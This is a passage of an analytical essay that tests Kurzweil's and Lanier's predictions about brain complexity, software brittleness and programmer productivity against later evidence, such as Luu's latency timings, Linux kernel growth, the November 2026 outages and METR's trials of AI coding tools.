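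Kurzweil himself proposed reverse-engineering the brain. He described it as several hundred regions, each with its own types of neuron, pattern of connections and way of processing information. Researchers would scan a region, build a mathematical model of what its neurons do, and work out how the region transforms the signals that reach it. They would then write software that performs the same transformation. The software wouldn't have to imitate every neuron, and Kurzweil said that reproducing only the region's function often took much less computation.

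Kurzweil's main example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. Kurzweil reported that when Watts used his model to prepare sound for a speech recogniser, the recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems couldn't do. He called it "conservative" to expect detailed models of all brain regions within thirty years. He didn't claim that modelling the brain was the only route to AI, and he expected engineers to combine what they learned from it with other methods.

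Kurzweil's answer to brittleness was to use the methods of his own field, pattern recognition, which relied on neural networks, genetic algorithms and Markov models. A Markov model treats something like speech as a series of steps between states and estimates the probability of each step from examples. A programmer who tried to write rules for recognising the word "seven" would have to foresee every accent, and a voice that broke one rule might make the program fail. With a neural network, the programmer writes a fairly short training procedure, and the recordings determine thousands of numbers inside the network, called weights. No single weight matters much, so a slightly unusual voice usually only makes its result a little less certain. Programmers can make the system more complex by adding weights and data, without adding rules that they must keep consistent.

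Kurzweil was replying directly to Lanier's manifesto, which argued that software becomes more brittle as its code grows. He cautioned that self-organising methods were no "easy short cut" to intelligence. They also leave part of Lanier's problem unsolved, because a neural network still runs on an ordinary operating system that can crash. But a crash only interrupts the program, which is no less intelligent once restarted.

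Kurzweil also used the brain to answer the complaint about superlinear scaling. The connections between neurons, he wrote, work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet people think in real time. In *The Singularity*, he credited the brain with 20 million billion calculations a second, spread over 100 trillion connections that all work at once, or 200 calculations a second for each connection. At that rate, a person who recognises a face in half a second can have used a chain of only about a hundred steps, although trillions of connections may have worked on each step. The brain's method therefore can't require a sequence of calculations that becomes too long to finish as the problem grows. The argument doesn't help with indexing a laptop, but it gives good reason to think that superlinear scaling doesn't rule out machine intelligence.

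### Twenty-three million bytes

Kurzweil also argued that the brain was not too complicated to copy. He started from the fact that each brain develops from a single cell.

Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each pair has four possibilities and so carries two bits, which gives the whole genome six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounded this up to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive, and one sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. He estimated that removing the redundancy leaves only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than the size of Microsoft Word at the time.

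The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Kurzweil calculated that listing them would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. The genome therefore can't list them and must instead specify processes that begin with partly random wiring, which then organises itself as the person encounters the world. Kurzweil concluded that the program for the initial design is "not extreme in its complexity".

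Neuroscientists have since made the central step of this argument independently. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated that it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 100 billion neurons a connection leads to, because log₂(10¹¹) is about 37. A list of 100 trillion connections would then need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold. Zador concluded that the genome must contain rules for wiring rather than a wiring diagram. A genome could specify every connection in a worm with 302 neurons, but not in a mammal.

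The 23-million-byte figure is much less reliable. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil put the brain's share at 12 million bytes, but by 2010 he gave 50 million for the genome and about half of that for the brain. He also later called the reduction lossless compression, meaning that the original could be recovered exactly. But *DNA-COMPACT*, which tested compression programs on DNA, found that repeats in human sequences are often only approximate copies, so a lossless method would have to record all the small differences.

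It makes more sense to treat his figure as a guess at how much of the genome matters, which can be checked by comparing species. If mutations at some position in the DNA are harmful, natural selection removes them, and the position stays much the same in related species. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reported an estimate from 240 species of mammal that selection has preserved at least 332 million bases of the human genome. At two bits each, they hold 83 million bytes, between three and four times Kurzweil's figure. This correction does little to weaken his argument, because even the entire genome is tiny beside a list of the brain's connections.

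### The cell, the body and the world

The best-known objection came nine years later. In August 2010 the press reported a talk in which Kurzweil equated 25 million bytes with a million lines of code and suggested that this might be enough to simulate a brain. P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, responded scathingly in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), writing that the genome "is not the program; it's the data". He argued that the program is the development of the whole organism, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings.

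Myers picked out a protein called RHEB, a chain of 184 amino acids, which he thought Kurzweil would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists couldn't work out what it does from its sequence alone. They had to discover by experiment that it switches on one group of proteins and switches off another, and so helps to control how cells grow. Myers concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get from the genome to a brain.

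Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome, and had used the genome only to show that the brain's design contains a limited amount of information. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, rejected this as well. He argued that if a small seed starts a process and later interactions keep adding information, the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result, just as the number of transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show that Microsoft Word is simple.

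Information theory can settle part of this dispute. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces *x*. Then, apart from a small overhead for joining the pieces together,

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg cell) + K(laws of physics and chemistry) + K(everything that comes in from outside).

Myers was right that the genome is only one term on the right-hand side, but wrong to suggest that interactions can add information without limit. When cells already specified by the genome and the egg interact according to fixed laws, the result may look very complicated, but its shortest description doesn't grow unless new information comes from outside or from chance.

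The other terms are also less of a problem for Kurzweil than they first appear. *Constructive connectomics*, which studies how nerve fibres find their way through a growing brain, treats growth as decompressing the wiring from information in the fertilised cell. That cell contains more than DNA, but it is still only one cell. The laws of chemistry are the same for everyone. Random details of wiring add a lot to the description of any particular brain, but a designer could replace them with other random details.

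The neurologist Steven Novella (2010), in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs light to develop properly, and the language areas need to hear speech. This is a fair correction to Kurzweil's talk of an initial design, but Kurzweil had written in 2001 that experience shapes the connections, and he expected to educate his machines. Programmers can record the light and speech instead of writing them. Myers's Intel comparison has the same weakness, because Word comes to the processor from outside and so resembles what a person learns, not what the genome builds.

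Some animals also need very little input from their environment. Zador pointed out that a colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice of one species still dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents when foster mothers of another species raise them. A small genome in a suitable cell can evidently produce circuits that already work.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with artificial neural networks. They labeled each neuron in a large network with a string of ones and zeros. A much smaller network, which represented the genome, used the labels of two neurons to calculate how strongly to connect them. The large network had about 600,000 weights and the small one about 2,000. Using the generated weights without further training, the large network identified 94% of handwritten digits correctly, compared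 with about 98% for a fully trained one. When the researchers shuffled those weights, the large network did no better than chance, which showed that its accuracy came from the pattern of connections. With a thousandfold compression, the large network still identified 79% of the digits correctly.

These compressions are far smaller than the brain's, and the task is much easier than anything Kurzweil had in mind. How Shuvaev and colleagues found the small network also matters for his argument. They repeatedly trained the large network on the task and fitted the small one to the result. A short specification existed, but they couldn't have written it down without first training the large network.

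The genome argument has the same gap. If a programmer can write 10,000 lines of code a year, ten programmers could write a million lines in ten years, even without the growth in productivity that Kurzweil described. The obstacle was that nobody knew which million lines to write, and the small size of the genome doesn't help with that. The design evolved through variation and selection in an immense number of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

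Reading the genome wouldn't reveal the design either. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compared the genome to the compressed code inside a type of neural network that learns to generate pictures. Such a network compresses what it has learned about horses into a short list of numbers, and a decoder expands the list into a new picture of a horse. No single number stands for the legs or the mane. In an organism, the cells of the embryo act as the decoder, and they have to build further decoders as they multiply. On this account, the genome is neither an ordinary program, with one instruction after another, nor simply data. A programmer can't use it without reproducing what the cells do, and simulating a growing embryo molecule by molecule would take a vast amount of computation, even if its starting code were short.

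Kurzweil's plan avoided this by studying the finished brain, but it depended on how quickly neuroscientists could understand what they saw, and he had much less evidence about that. He said that the speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year, and that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially. Myers objected that Kurzweil had no measure of how much researchers already understood or still needed to understand, so he had no quantity to apply the growth rate to. Lanier had made the same distinction between quantity and quality about computers. Twice as much scanning data doesn't necessarily produce twice as much understanding, just as a processor that runs twice as fast doesn't make a program twice as good.

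Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the genome project, but Novella explained why it might mislead. Reading the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as reading the first, he wrote, so faster machines sped up the whole project. (This slightly understated the difficulty, because the most repetitive 8% wasn't fully sequenced until 2022.) In brain research, each advance had exposed more complexity. Researchers had made the most progress with regions such as the primary visual cortex, where neurons form an orderly map of what the eye sees, and Novella warned against assuming that the regions for abstract thought would be as easy to understand.

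## Has ordinary software become slower and more fragile?

Lanier's complaints about ordinary software are easier to check than Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain. Lanier said that software responded more slowly than it used to and became harder to change as it grew, and that it was nearly impossible to make a complex program both reliable and easy to modify. Since then, an engineer has timed old and new computers with a camera, programmers have repeatedly counted the lines of code in Linux, and several very large computer systems failed within one week of November 2026.

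### Timing a keypress

Kurzweil had answered Lanier's complaint about slow keypresses by telling anyone who thought the old programs were better to "go use them".

In *Computer latency* (2017), the engineer Dan Luu tested his feeling that modern computers were slower than the ones of his childhood. He filmed thirteen computers with a high-speed camera and timed the delay from the moment a key began to move until the screen had finished showing the character. The camera took 240 pictures a second, about one every four milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and he filmed the quickest machines again at 1,000 pictures a second. He kept each computer close to its default settings, typed into its built-in command window, and rounded the results to the nearest ten milliseconds. The table shows some of the results.

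| Computer | Year | Processor clock | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 1 MHz | 60 ms |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 1 MHz | 30 ms |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 5 MHz | 300 ms |
| NeXT cube | 1988 | 25 MHz | 150 ms |
| Macintosh Color Classic | 1993 | 16 MHz | 90 ms |
| iMac G4 with Mac OS 9 | 2002 | 800 MHz | 70 ms |
| iMac G4 with Mac OS X | 2002 | 800 MHz | 120 ms |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | 2.6 GHz | 100 ms |
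| PowerSpec G405 with Windows | 2017 | 4.2 GHz | 200 ms |

The PowerSpec's processor ran at 4,200 times the clock speed of the Apple's, but the PowerSpec took almost seven times as long to show a letter. Luu pointed out that data can travel from New York to Tokyo, then to London and back to New York, in slightly less time than the PowerSpec took.

Lanier was comparing 2000 with about 1985, and Luu timed no computer made between 1993 and 2002, so these figures don't quite test Lanier's claim. The 2002 iMac was slower than an Apple IIe but faster than a Symbolics, an expensive workstation designed for AI programming. Cheap home computers of the 1980s were very quick because they ran one simple program at a time, while workstations with elaborate software were already slow. Lanier was therefore right about only some of the computers he might have remembered.

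The iMac is the most useful case because the same computer ran both Mac OS 9 and Mac OS X. Apple had built Mac OS X on Unix, the system Lanier had hated in the 1970s. Switching to it added 50 milliseconds of delay, though some of this may come from the command windows, since Luu found that a fast one and a slow one could differ by 20 or 30 milliseconds.

The PowerSpec's 200 milliseconds is a misleadingly high figure, because the computer's connection to the screen could refresh the picture only thirty times a second. When Luu fitted a cheap video card that allowed sixty, the delay under Linux fell from 170 milliseconds to 90. He also tested only the devices he happened to come across, so we can't use the results to judge the average computer of any year.

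Handheld devices don't show a steady decline either. Luu timed how long each took to start scrolling a web page, or to do something similar if it couldn't scroll. A Palm Pilot from 1996 took 490 milliseconds. Every iPhone he tried, from 2009 to 2017, took between 70 and 90 milliseconds, even though their processors had become much faster.

It isn't certain how much of this people notice. The research laboratory Ink & Switch put the shortest noticeable delay after tapping a screen at about 70 milliseconds, but knew of no study that had measured this for typing. If the limit for typing is similar, most of the newer computers in the table are noticeably slow, but the Apple IIe isn't.

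### Where the milliseconds go

Kurzweil had expected faster chips to remove the delays if users stopped asking for new functions. Luu's test comes fairly close to checking this prediction, because displaying one letter was the same job in 2017 as in 1983. Processors became thousands of times faster in between, but the delay didn't go away.

This is because computing takes up very little of the delay. Luu quoted a sketch by Andy Matuschak, who used to work on the iPhone's software, of how a phone handles a touch. The touch panel checks for fingers perhaps 120 times a second, so it may take up to 8 milliseconds to detect one. The operating system then passes the touch from one program to another, and each may be busy with something else. The application works out how to respond and sends its changes to another program that draws the picture. The picture may then wait behind earlier ones. Matuschak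 thought that the work itself usually took only a few milliseconds of processor time. On an Apple IIe, by contrast, one simple piece of code reads the key and writes the letter into the memory that the screen displays.

Luu estimated the effect of the screen by running one gaming computer at several refresh rates. The results fit a simple formula:

delay = 36 ms + 2.5 × (time between refreshes).

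The formula adds 36 milliseconds to two and a half refresh intervals. A new picture waits half an interval, on average, for the next refresh, and it probably spends the other two waiting behind two finished pictures already in the queue. At 24 refreshes a second, the interval is 42 milliseconds and the formula gives 140, which is what Luu measured. At 60, 120 and 165 refreshes a second, it gives 78, 57 and 51 milliseconds, and Luu measured 80, 60 and 50. Even if the screen refreshed instantly, 36 milliseconds would remain, slightly more than the whole delay on an Apple IIe.

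A faster processor does little to shorten these waits, so Kurzweil was wrong to expect faster chips to remove them. Lanier's point about superlinear scaling doesn't explain them either, because the data is still just one letter.

Kurzweil was right that users got something in return. Passing messages between programs takes time, but it lets many programs from different companies run on one computer without their developers planning for each other. Luu found a similar tradeoff in keyboards. An Apple IIe has a dedicated chip that checks its keys 556 times a second. Many modern keyboards use a general-purpose processor that checks the keys only 100 to 200 times a second but lets the owner reprogram them. Newer computers also get far more work done per second, even if they take longer to respond to each keypress.

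The delays aren't inevitable. Luu found that an iPad Pro with Apple's electronic pencil responded in 30 milliseconds, as fast as the Apple IIe. Apple's engineers achieved this by adding complexity. They made the touch panel and screen refresh more often and removed unnecessary queues from the software. Some developers of command-window programs also reduced their delays after somebody published measurements of them. Until then, public tests had compared only how much text the programs could display per second, so developers had worked on that. Response times therefore seem to depend mostly on what companies and programmers choose to improve, which counts against Lanier's suspicion that the difficulty is intrinsic to software.

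### How much speed programs leave unused

Lanier argued more broadly that software grows bloated enough to use up whatever the hardware provides. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) treated this bloat as an opportunity in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*. They argued that silicon transistors can't get much smaller, so future speed gains will have to come largely from better software, algorithms and hardware architecture.

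Charles Leiserson of MIT showed how large those gains can be by multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. This takes about 69 billion multiplications and as many additions. The times below come from course material published by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

| Version of the program | Running time | Gain over the version before |
|---|---|---|
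| Python | 21,042 seconds | |
| Java | 2,387 seconds | 8.8 times |
| C | 1,156 seconds | 2.1 times |
| C, with the loops in a different order | 178 seconds | 6.5 times |
| Compiler set to optimise | 55 seconds | 3.3 times |
| Loops shared among the processor's cores | 3.0 seconds | 18 times |
| Work split repeatedly into smaller blocks | 1.3 seconds | 2.3 times |
| Compiler uses instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.70 seconds | 1.9 times |
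| Programmer chooses those instructions by hand | 0.39 seconds | 1.8 times |

The last version is 53,292 times as fast as the first. Reordering the loops keeps the arithmetic the same but lets the program use numbers in the order they are stored in memory, so the processor spends less time waiting for them.

A factor of 53,292 is almost sixteen doublings. At Lanier's rate of one doubling every eighteen months, a programmer who writes the simplest Python version gives up more than twenty-three years of hardware progress. But this doesn't show that software has become slower since 2000, because careless programs wasted speed then too. Matrix multiplication is also unusually easy to speed up, and Leiserson told MIT CSAIL that most applications wouldn't see such a gain.

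One part of the gap did widen after Lanier wrote. Until about 2004, processors got 40 or 50% faster each year at carrying out a single sequence of instructions, so existing programs sped up without any changes. Manufacturers then began to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. A program written for one core gets little benefit from the others until somebody rewrites it. In Leiserson's example, using all the cores and the special instructions accounts for a factor of about 140 in the speedup.

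Programmers often have a good reason not to make a program as fast as it could be. SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, pointed out that an integer in Python takes up 24 bytes instead of 4 because the language stores extra information with each number. With that information, programmers don't have to keep track of types and memory by hand. This can be a sensible trade when computing is cheap and programmers are expensive, even though the program looks bloated to someone who only measures its speed.

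Programmers don't all have to do the tuning themselves. An Intel library of mathematical routines multiplied the same matrices in 0.41 seconds, almost as fast as the best hand-tuned version, and a Python programmer can call such a library with a single line. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and a few specialists can make that operation fast for everyone, even if most other software stays slow.

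However, Leiserson and colleagues expected these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and to suffer from diminishing returns, unlike the smooth exponential improvement that Kurzweil claimed for software.

### The growth of Linux

Lanier regarded Linux as an embarrassing return to the past. It is a good test of his claim that programs become harder to change as they grow, because its source code is public and people have been counting its lines since the 1990s. Most counts cover the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which allocates processor time and memory and communicates with devices.

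In *Evolution in Open Source Software*, Godfrey and Tu studied 96 versions of the Linux kernel up to January 2000. They expected its growth to be slowing because Manny Lehman and his colleagues had found that large commercial systems grew more slowly as they became bigger and more complex. Linux also had hundreds of loosely organised contributors, many of them unpaid, who might prefer writing new features to tidying old code.

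Instead, growth had accelerated. The kernel went from 165,000 lines in March 1994 to 2.2 million in January 2000. Leaving out comments and blank lines, its size *d* days after the first official release was close to

0.21*d*² + 252*d* + 90,055 lines.

The kernel therefore grew by about 250 lines a day at the start and by about 1,150 a day in January 2000.

If the kernel had kept growing at 1,150 lines a day, it would have reached about 12.5 million lines by February 2026, and if it had followed the formula, about 31.5 million. In a post below the article *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026), an editor of the Linux news site LWN reported 19.2 million lines of C in the version released that month. His count excluded comments, blank lines and header files (which hold shared definitions), whereas Godfrey and Tu had included header files. So the kernel has clearly grown faster than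 a constant 1,150 lines a day since 2000, though it may have fallen behind the formula.

Another reader's count, which included comments and blank lines, came to 36.6 million lines, almost seventeen times the kernel's size in January 2000. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) gave a higher figure in July, based on a different counting program.

Programmers also change the kernel very often. Corbet reported that 2,141 developers contributed 14,344 sets of changes to the February version over a seventy-day cycle, or about 205 sets a day. For 56% of the sets, at least one other person had put their name to a review.

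### Why size didn't stop it changing

The kernel's structure explains much of this. Godfrey and Tu found that more than 60% of the code consisted of drivers. A driver turns a general request, such as "send this data", into the steps a particular network card or disk requires. Drivers can be long and complicated, but they depend very little on one another. Each new driver therefore adds one connection to the core rather than a possible clash with every other driver.

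Most computers also need only a few of the drivers. Godfrey and Tu estimated that any working copy of Linux used between 15% and 50% of the source files. The parts of the kernel that every computer needs made up a small share of the total. Drivers still make up about 60% of the code, according to Command Linux, a website that compiles statistics.

Lanier was right that old code accumulates. Godfrey and Tu noticed that drivers for obsolete hardware tended to survive in case somebody still needed them, often with nobody maintaining them. But lock-in wasn't permanent. In *Linux 7.1-rc1*, Torvalds (2026) announced that developers were removing support for the i486, a 1989 processor, and for some very old networking hardware to reduce maintenance work. They still added more code than they removed.

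Not every project has Linux's structure. In 2000 the maintainers of Perl, a programming language, were redesigning its core because they felt it had become almost unmaintainable. One of them said that newcomers needed "indoctrination in all the mysteries" before they could change much without breaking more than they added. This is very close to what Lanier described. Linux's accelerating growth also seems unusual, since many other open-source systems have grown at a roughly constant rate. But even constant growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that size brings a program to a halt.

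This evidence doesn't refute two parts of Lanier's argument. The line counts show that people could keep adding to Linux, but they don't measure whether each change took more effort than before. Most of the growth went into supporting more devices and types of processor, while Linux remained recognisably a version of Unix. This fits Lanier's observation that the slow layers of a system keep their character while the fast ones multiply.

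### Counting the faults

A program seventeen times as long will probably contain more mistakes, even if its programmers are just as careful. But Lanier's idea of brittleness requires the number of faults, or the damage they do, to grow faster than the program.

Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reported a slide by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's main developers, which counted the vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker might be able to exploit) found per release. The count rose from about 500 in version 6.9 to about 1,200 in 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in 7.2.

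But AI tools had started searching the code, and the kernel hadn't become four times as large between those versions. According to TechSpot (2026), reports of vulnerabilities rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day over two years, and most of the documented vulnerabilities were minor or affected obsolete drivers and features. The number of faults people find depends on how hard they look, so these counts are very weak evidence about whether larger programs have more faults per line. They do show that the kernel already contained a great many faults that thousands of human developers had missed.

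Finding a fault is only part of the work. Torvalds complained in May 2026 that the private mailing list for security reports had become "almost entirely unmanageable", partly because different people's AI tools kept reporting the same bugs. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* said people still wrote the fixes. According to the blog Hyrax, 29% of the changes in Linux 7.2 were labelled as fixes, the highest share so far.

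The large number of reports has also given developers a reason to delete old code. TechSpot reported that developers removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, a kind of digital telephone line, which together had contained dozens of vulnerabilities. Lanier expected legacy code to dominate large programs because removing it was so much trouble. In this case, the developers removed it after AI tools made it harder to keep.

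### Seven failures in a week

The computer failures of November 2026 are mostly relevant to how safely people can modify complex software. The table is based on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026).

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | Failure during a server upgrade, involving a "latent defect" in a network fix begun in the summer |
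| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States, for more than four hours | Malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights | System outage, with no further cause reported |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions | Software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | Internal update |
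| 17 November | Marriott | Signing in to its website and app | Technical problem |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance |

Microsoft, Apple and the NSA all ran into trouble while changing or maintaining something that had worked. Microsoft's case is especially close to the subtle incompatibilities Lanier had in mind. Its engineers introduced a fault while fixing a network, and the fault did no obvious harm for months until an upgrade elsewhere exposed it.

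Unlike Kurzweil's landing and patient-monitoring programs, the systems in the table serve enormous numbers of people and change constantly, so each man could point to real software that supported his view.

To show that software is becoming less reliable, we would need to count failures over many years and compare them with how much people used the systems, so one bad week isn't enough. The American government and the companies found no evidence that that week's failures were connected or that attackers had caused them. People depend on a few large providers much more than they did in 2000, so a failure can do more harm even if failures have become rarer.

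Microsoft's failure also interrupted the company's AI assistant, Copilot. This is probably the closest any event has come to Lanier's joke about a Windows crash saving humanity from the robots, but Copilot worked again once Microsoft had repaired the fault.

Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's. In October, AI had helped to uncover serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations rushed to install patches to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. In the same month as the outages, a company called Calif used AI to help find a bug in Java, another widely used language. On 17 November, American authorities urged everyone to install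 the patch for it.

Organisations have good reason to install patches quickly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cited a Google report that attackers use AI to work out which fault each patch corrects and attack computers that don't have it yet. But installing a patch immediately leaves less time to test it, and it may break the organisation's own systems. In 2000, the owner of an old program that worked could often leave it alone, which was one of the easier ways to live with brittle software. That has become much riskier now that AI can search old code so cheaply.

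Whether AI makes this problem better or worse depends on how well it can both find and repair faults in software. Justin Cappos, who teaches computer security at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was "not quite as good at creating patches for bugs" as at exploiting them. As long as that is true, AI will create more urgent repair work than it can do, and people will have to make many of the changes that Lanier thought so likely to go wrong.

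## How much human labour does software still take?

Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. Lanier expected maintaining computers to eventually occupy nearly everybody, and biologists to spend decades moving data by hand between incompatible programs.

### What a programmer produces

If Kurzweil's rate had held from July 2001 to December 2026, programmers would now be about nineteen times as productive. A job that once took a dozen people a year would take one person less than eight months. To check this, we need a measure of how much software someone produces, and all the usual measures have serious faults.

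Lines of code are the easiest to count. But a programmer who replaces 500 clumsy lines with 50 good ones has improved the program while apparently producing less than nothing. Most programs also contain a lot of code that nobody wrote for the occasion. *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* handles this by giving each kind of line its own weight:

equivalent lines = new + 0.65 × major modifications + 0.35 × minor modifications + 0.15 × reused + 0.08 × automatically generated + 0.02 × carried over.

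A programmer who writes 1,000 lines and reuses 4,000 therefore gets credit for 1,600. The choice of weight matters a great deal now that AI writes so much code. If 10,000 lines from a language model are classed as new, they get credit for 10,000, but if they are classed as automatically generated, they get credit for 800. Two analysts could disagree about the productivity of the same month's work by a factor of more than twelve.

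Function points measure what a program does for its users. An analyst counts things like input screens, reports, stored files and links to other programs, and gives more points to the complicated ones. The total doesn't depend on the programming language or on how wordy the code is. But it leaves out whether the program is fast, reliable or pleasant to use, and it can miss changes in how hard the job is. *Long Term Trends in Software Development*, by the software consultancy QSM, covers projects since 1980 and reports that business systems still perform much the same functions but now have to work with more platforms, more data and more other systems. A programmer may therefore need more time today to deliver the same number of function points.

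Economists often prefer to measure output by value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other firms. This at least reflects what customers will pay for. But once a program is finished, making another million copies costs almost nothing, so value added per programmer can rise sharply without anybody programming faster. Value added also understates the work that goes into Linux, because people can copy it for free.

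In *Software Productivity Measurement Using Multiple Size Measures*, Kitchenham and Mendes proposed measuring productivity with several size measures at once. They fit a statistical model that predicts a project's effort from whichever measures matter, then divide the predicted effort by the actual effort. A project that was predicted to take twenty months and took ten scores 2. This is a sensible way to compare projects with their contemporaries, but it is little use for measuring progress over decades unless the analyst fits the model to old projects and applies it to new ones. If every team became twice as fast and the analyst refitted the model, the typical score would still be about 1.

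### Decades of project records

The data series that seems to favour Kurzweil most comes from Finland. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* (Premraj, Shepperd and colleagues, 2005) analysed more than 600 projects that Finnish companies had recorded since 1978. Productivity improved markedly over the whole period, but less markedly from the 1990s onwards, and the trend wasn't smooth.

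This pattern is hard to reconcile with a fixed doubling time, which would have produced as large a proportional gain in the 1990s as in the 1980s. The Finnish companies improved quickly at first, then more slowly in the years when Kurzweil was writing. Premraj and colleagues also found large differences between companies and between business sectors, so a change in who contributed projects could look like a change in productivity. They were correcting an earlier analysis of their own, in which a clerical error had spoiled some of the results.

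QSM's analysis of its project records, by contrast, found that productivity had fallen along with project size and effort, so it had no doubling time. According to TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015), an average project took about two years in the early 1980s and had consistently taken ten or eleven months since 1995. Because projects had also become smaller, the shorter schedules don't show that productivity doubled.

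Programmers probably didn't become worse at their jobs. A small project still needs planning, testing and installation, so it tends to show less output per hour than a large one. Programmers also rely more and more on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, and a measure of output that gives little weight to borrowed code will miss most of the benefit. Three people can now build an online shop with a free operating system, a free database and a rented payment service, and write only a small part of the software it needs.

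Kurzweil measured his teams by the objectives they achieved, which included the contribution of everything they borrowed. His estimate could be roughly right for what a small team can accomplish even if QSM is right about how much the team itself produces per hour. Nobody has forty years of data on the objectives teams achieved. Existing records support large gains in some periods and places, but not steady exponential growth at any particular rate.

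### What AI has changed

Between February and June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

The programmers had thought AI was making them about 20% faster. This casts doubt on Kurzweil's six-year figure, which rested on his memory of how much his teams had got done twenty-five years apart. If experienced people can get the direction of a change wrong within a few months, their impressions over decades deserve little weight.

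METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial and forty-seven new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group.

The second trial probably understates the benefit, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take twenty hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which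 probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026, but that its data was only very weak evidence of how much.

An 18% reduction in time, taken at face value, means a programmer gets 22% more done in the same time. At Kurzweil's rate, that gain would take about twenty-one months.

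The tools have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so these figures don't measure the agents' ability alone.

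An agent may greatly speed up a task that it can't finish alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers January to July, reported that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A single intervention might take a minute or an afternoon, and the success rates don't distinguish between the two.

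OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, each gets about two-thirds more done, a gain that would take more than four years at Kurzweil's rate. But the question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial is a good reason to be careful with the answers. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself said "humans are still central to AI development".

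*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest model, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Automating coding may speed up a project only a little, because writing code is only part of the work. QSM's *Let's Get Serious About Productivity* cites an estimate that writing code and testing its individual pieces takes about 30% of the effort on a medium or large project. If AI made this part twice as fast, the whole project would need 15% less effort. If AI removed this effort entirely, the other 70% would remain, and productivity would rise by only 43%. A company can therefore hand over most of its coding and still need most of its programmers. To raise productivity much further, AI has to help people decide what to build, design it, fit it into existing systems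 and find out whether it works. Agents are starting to do these things, so the limit implied by the 30% estimate, which describes teams of people, isn't permanent.

### The planet of helpdesks

Lanier's forecast about labour was much bolder than Kurzweil's. He wrote that if Moore's law continued for another twenty or thirty years, maintaining all that computation would "consume the efforts of almost every living person", and he called the result "a planet of helpdesks". He was partly joking, and claimed to welcome this because it would realise "the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means". But the forecast followed from his argument, because if software stays brittle while hardware multiplies, people will have far more broken software to fix.

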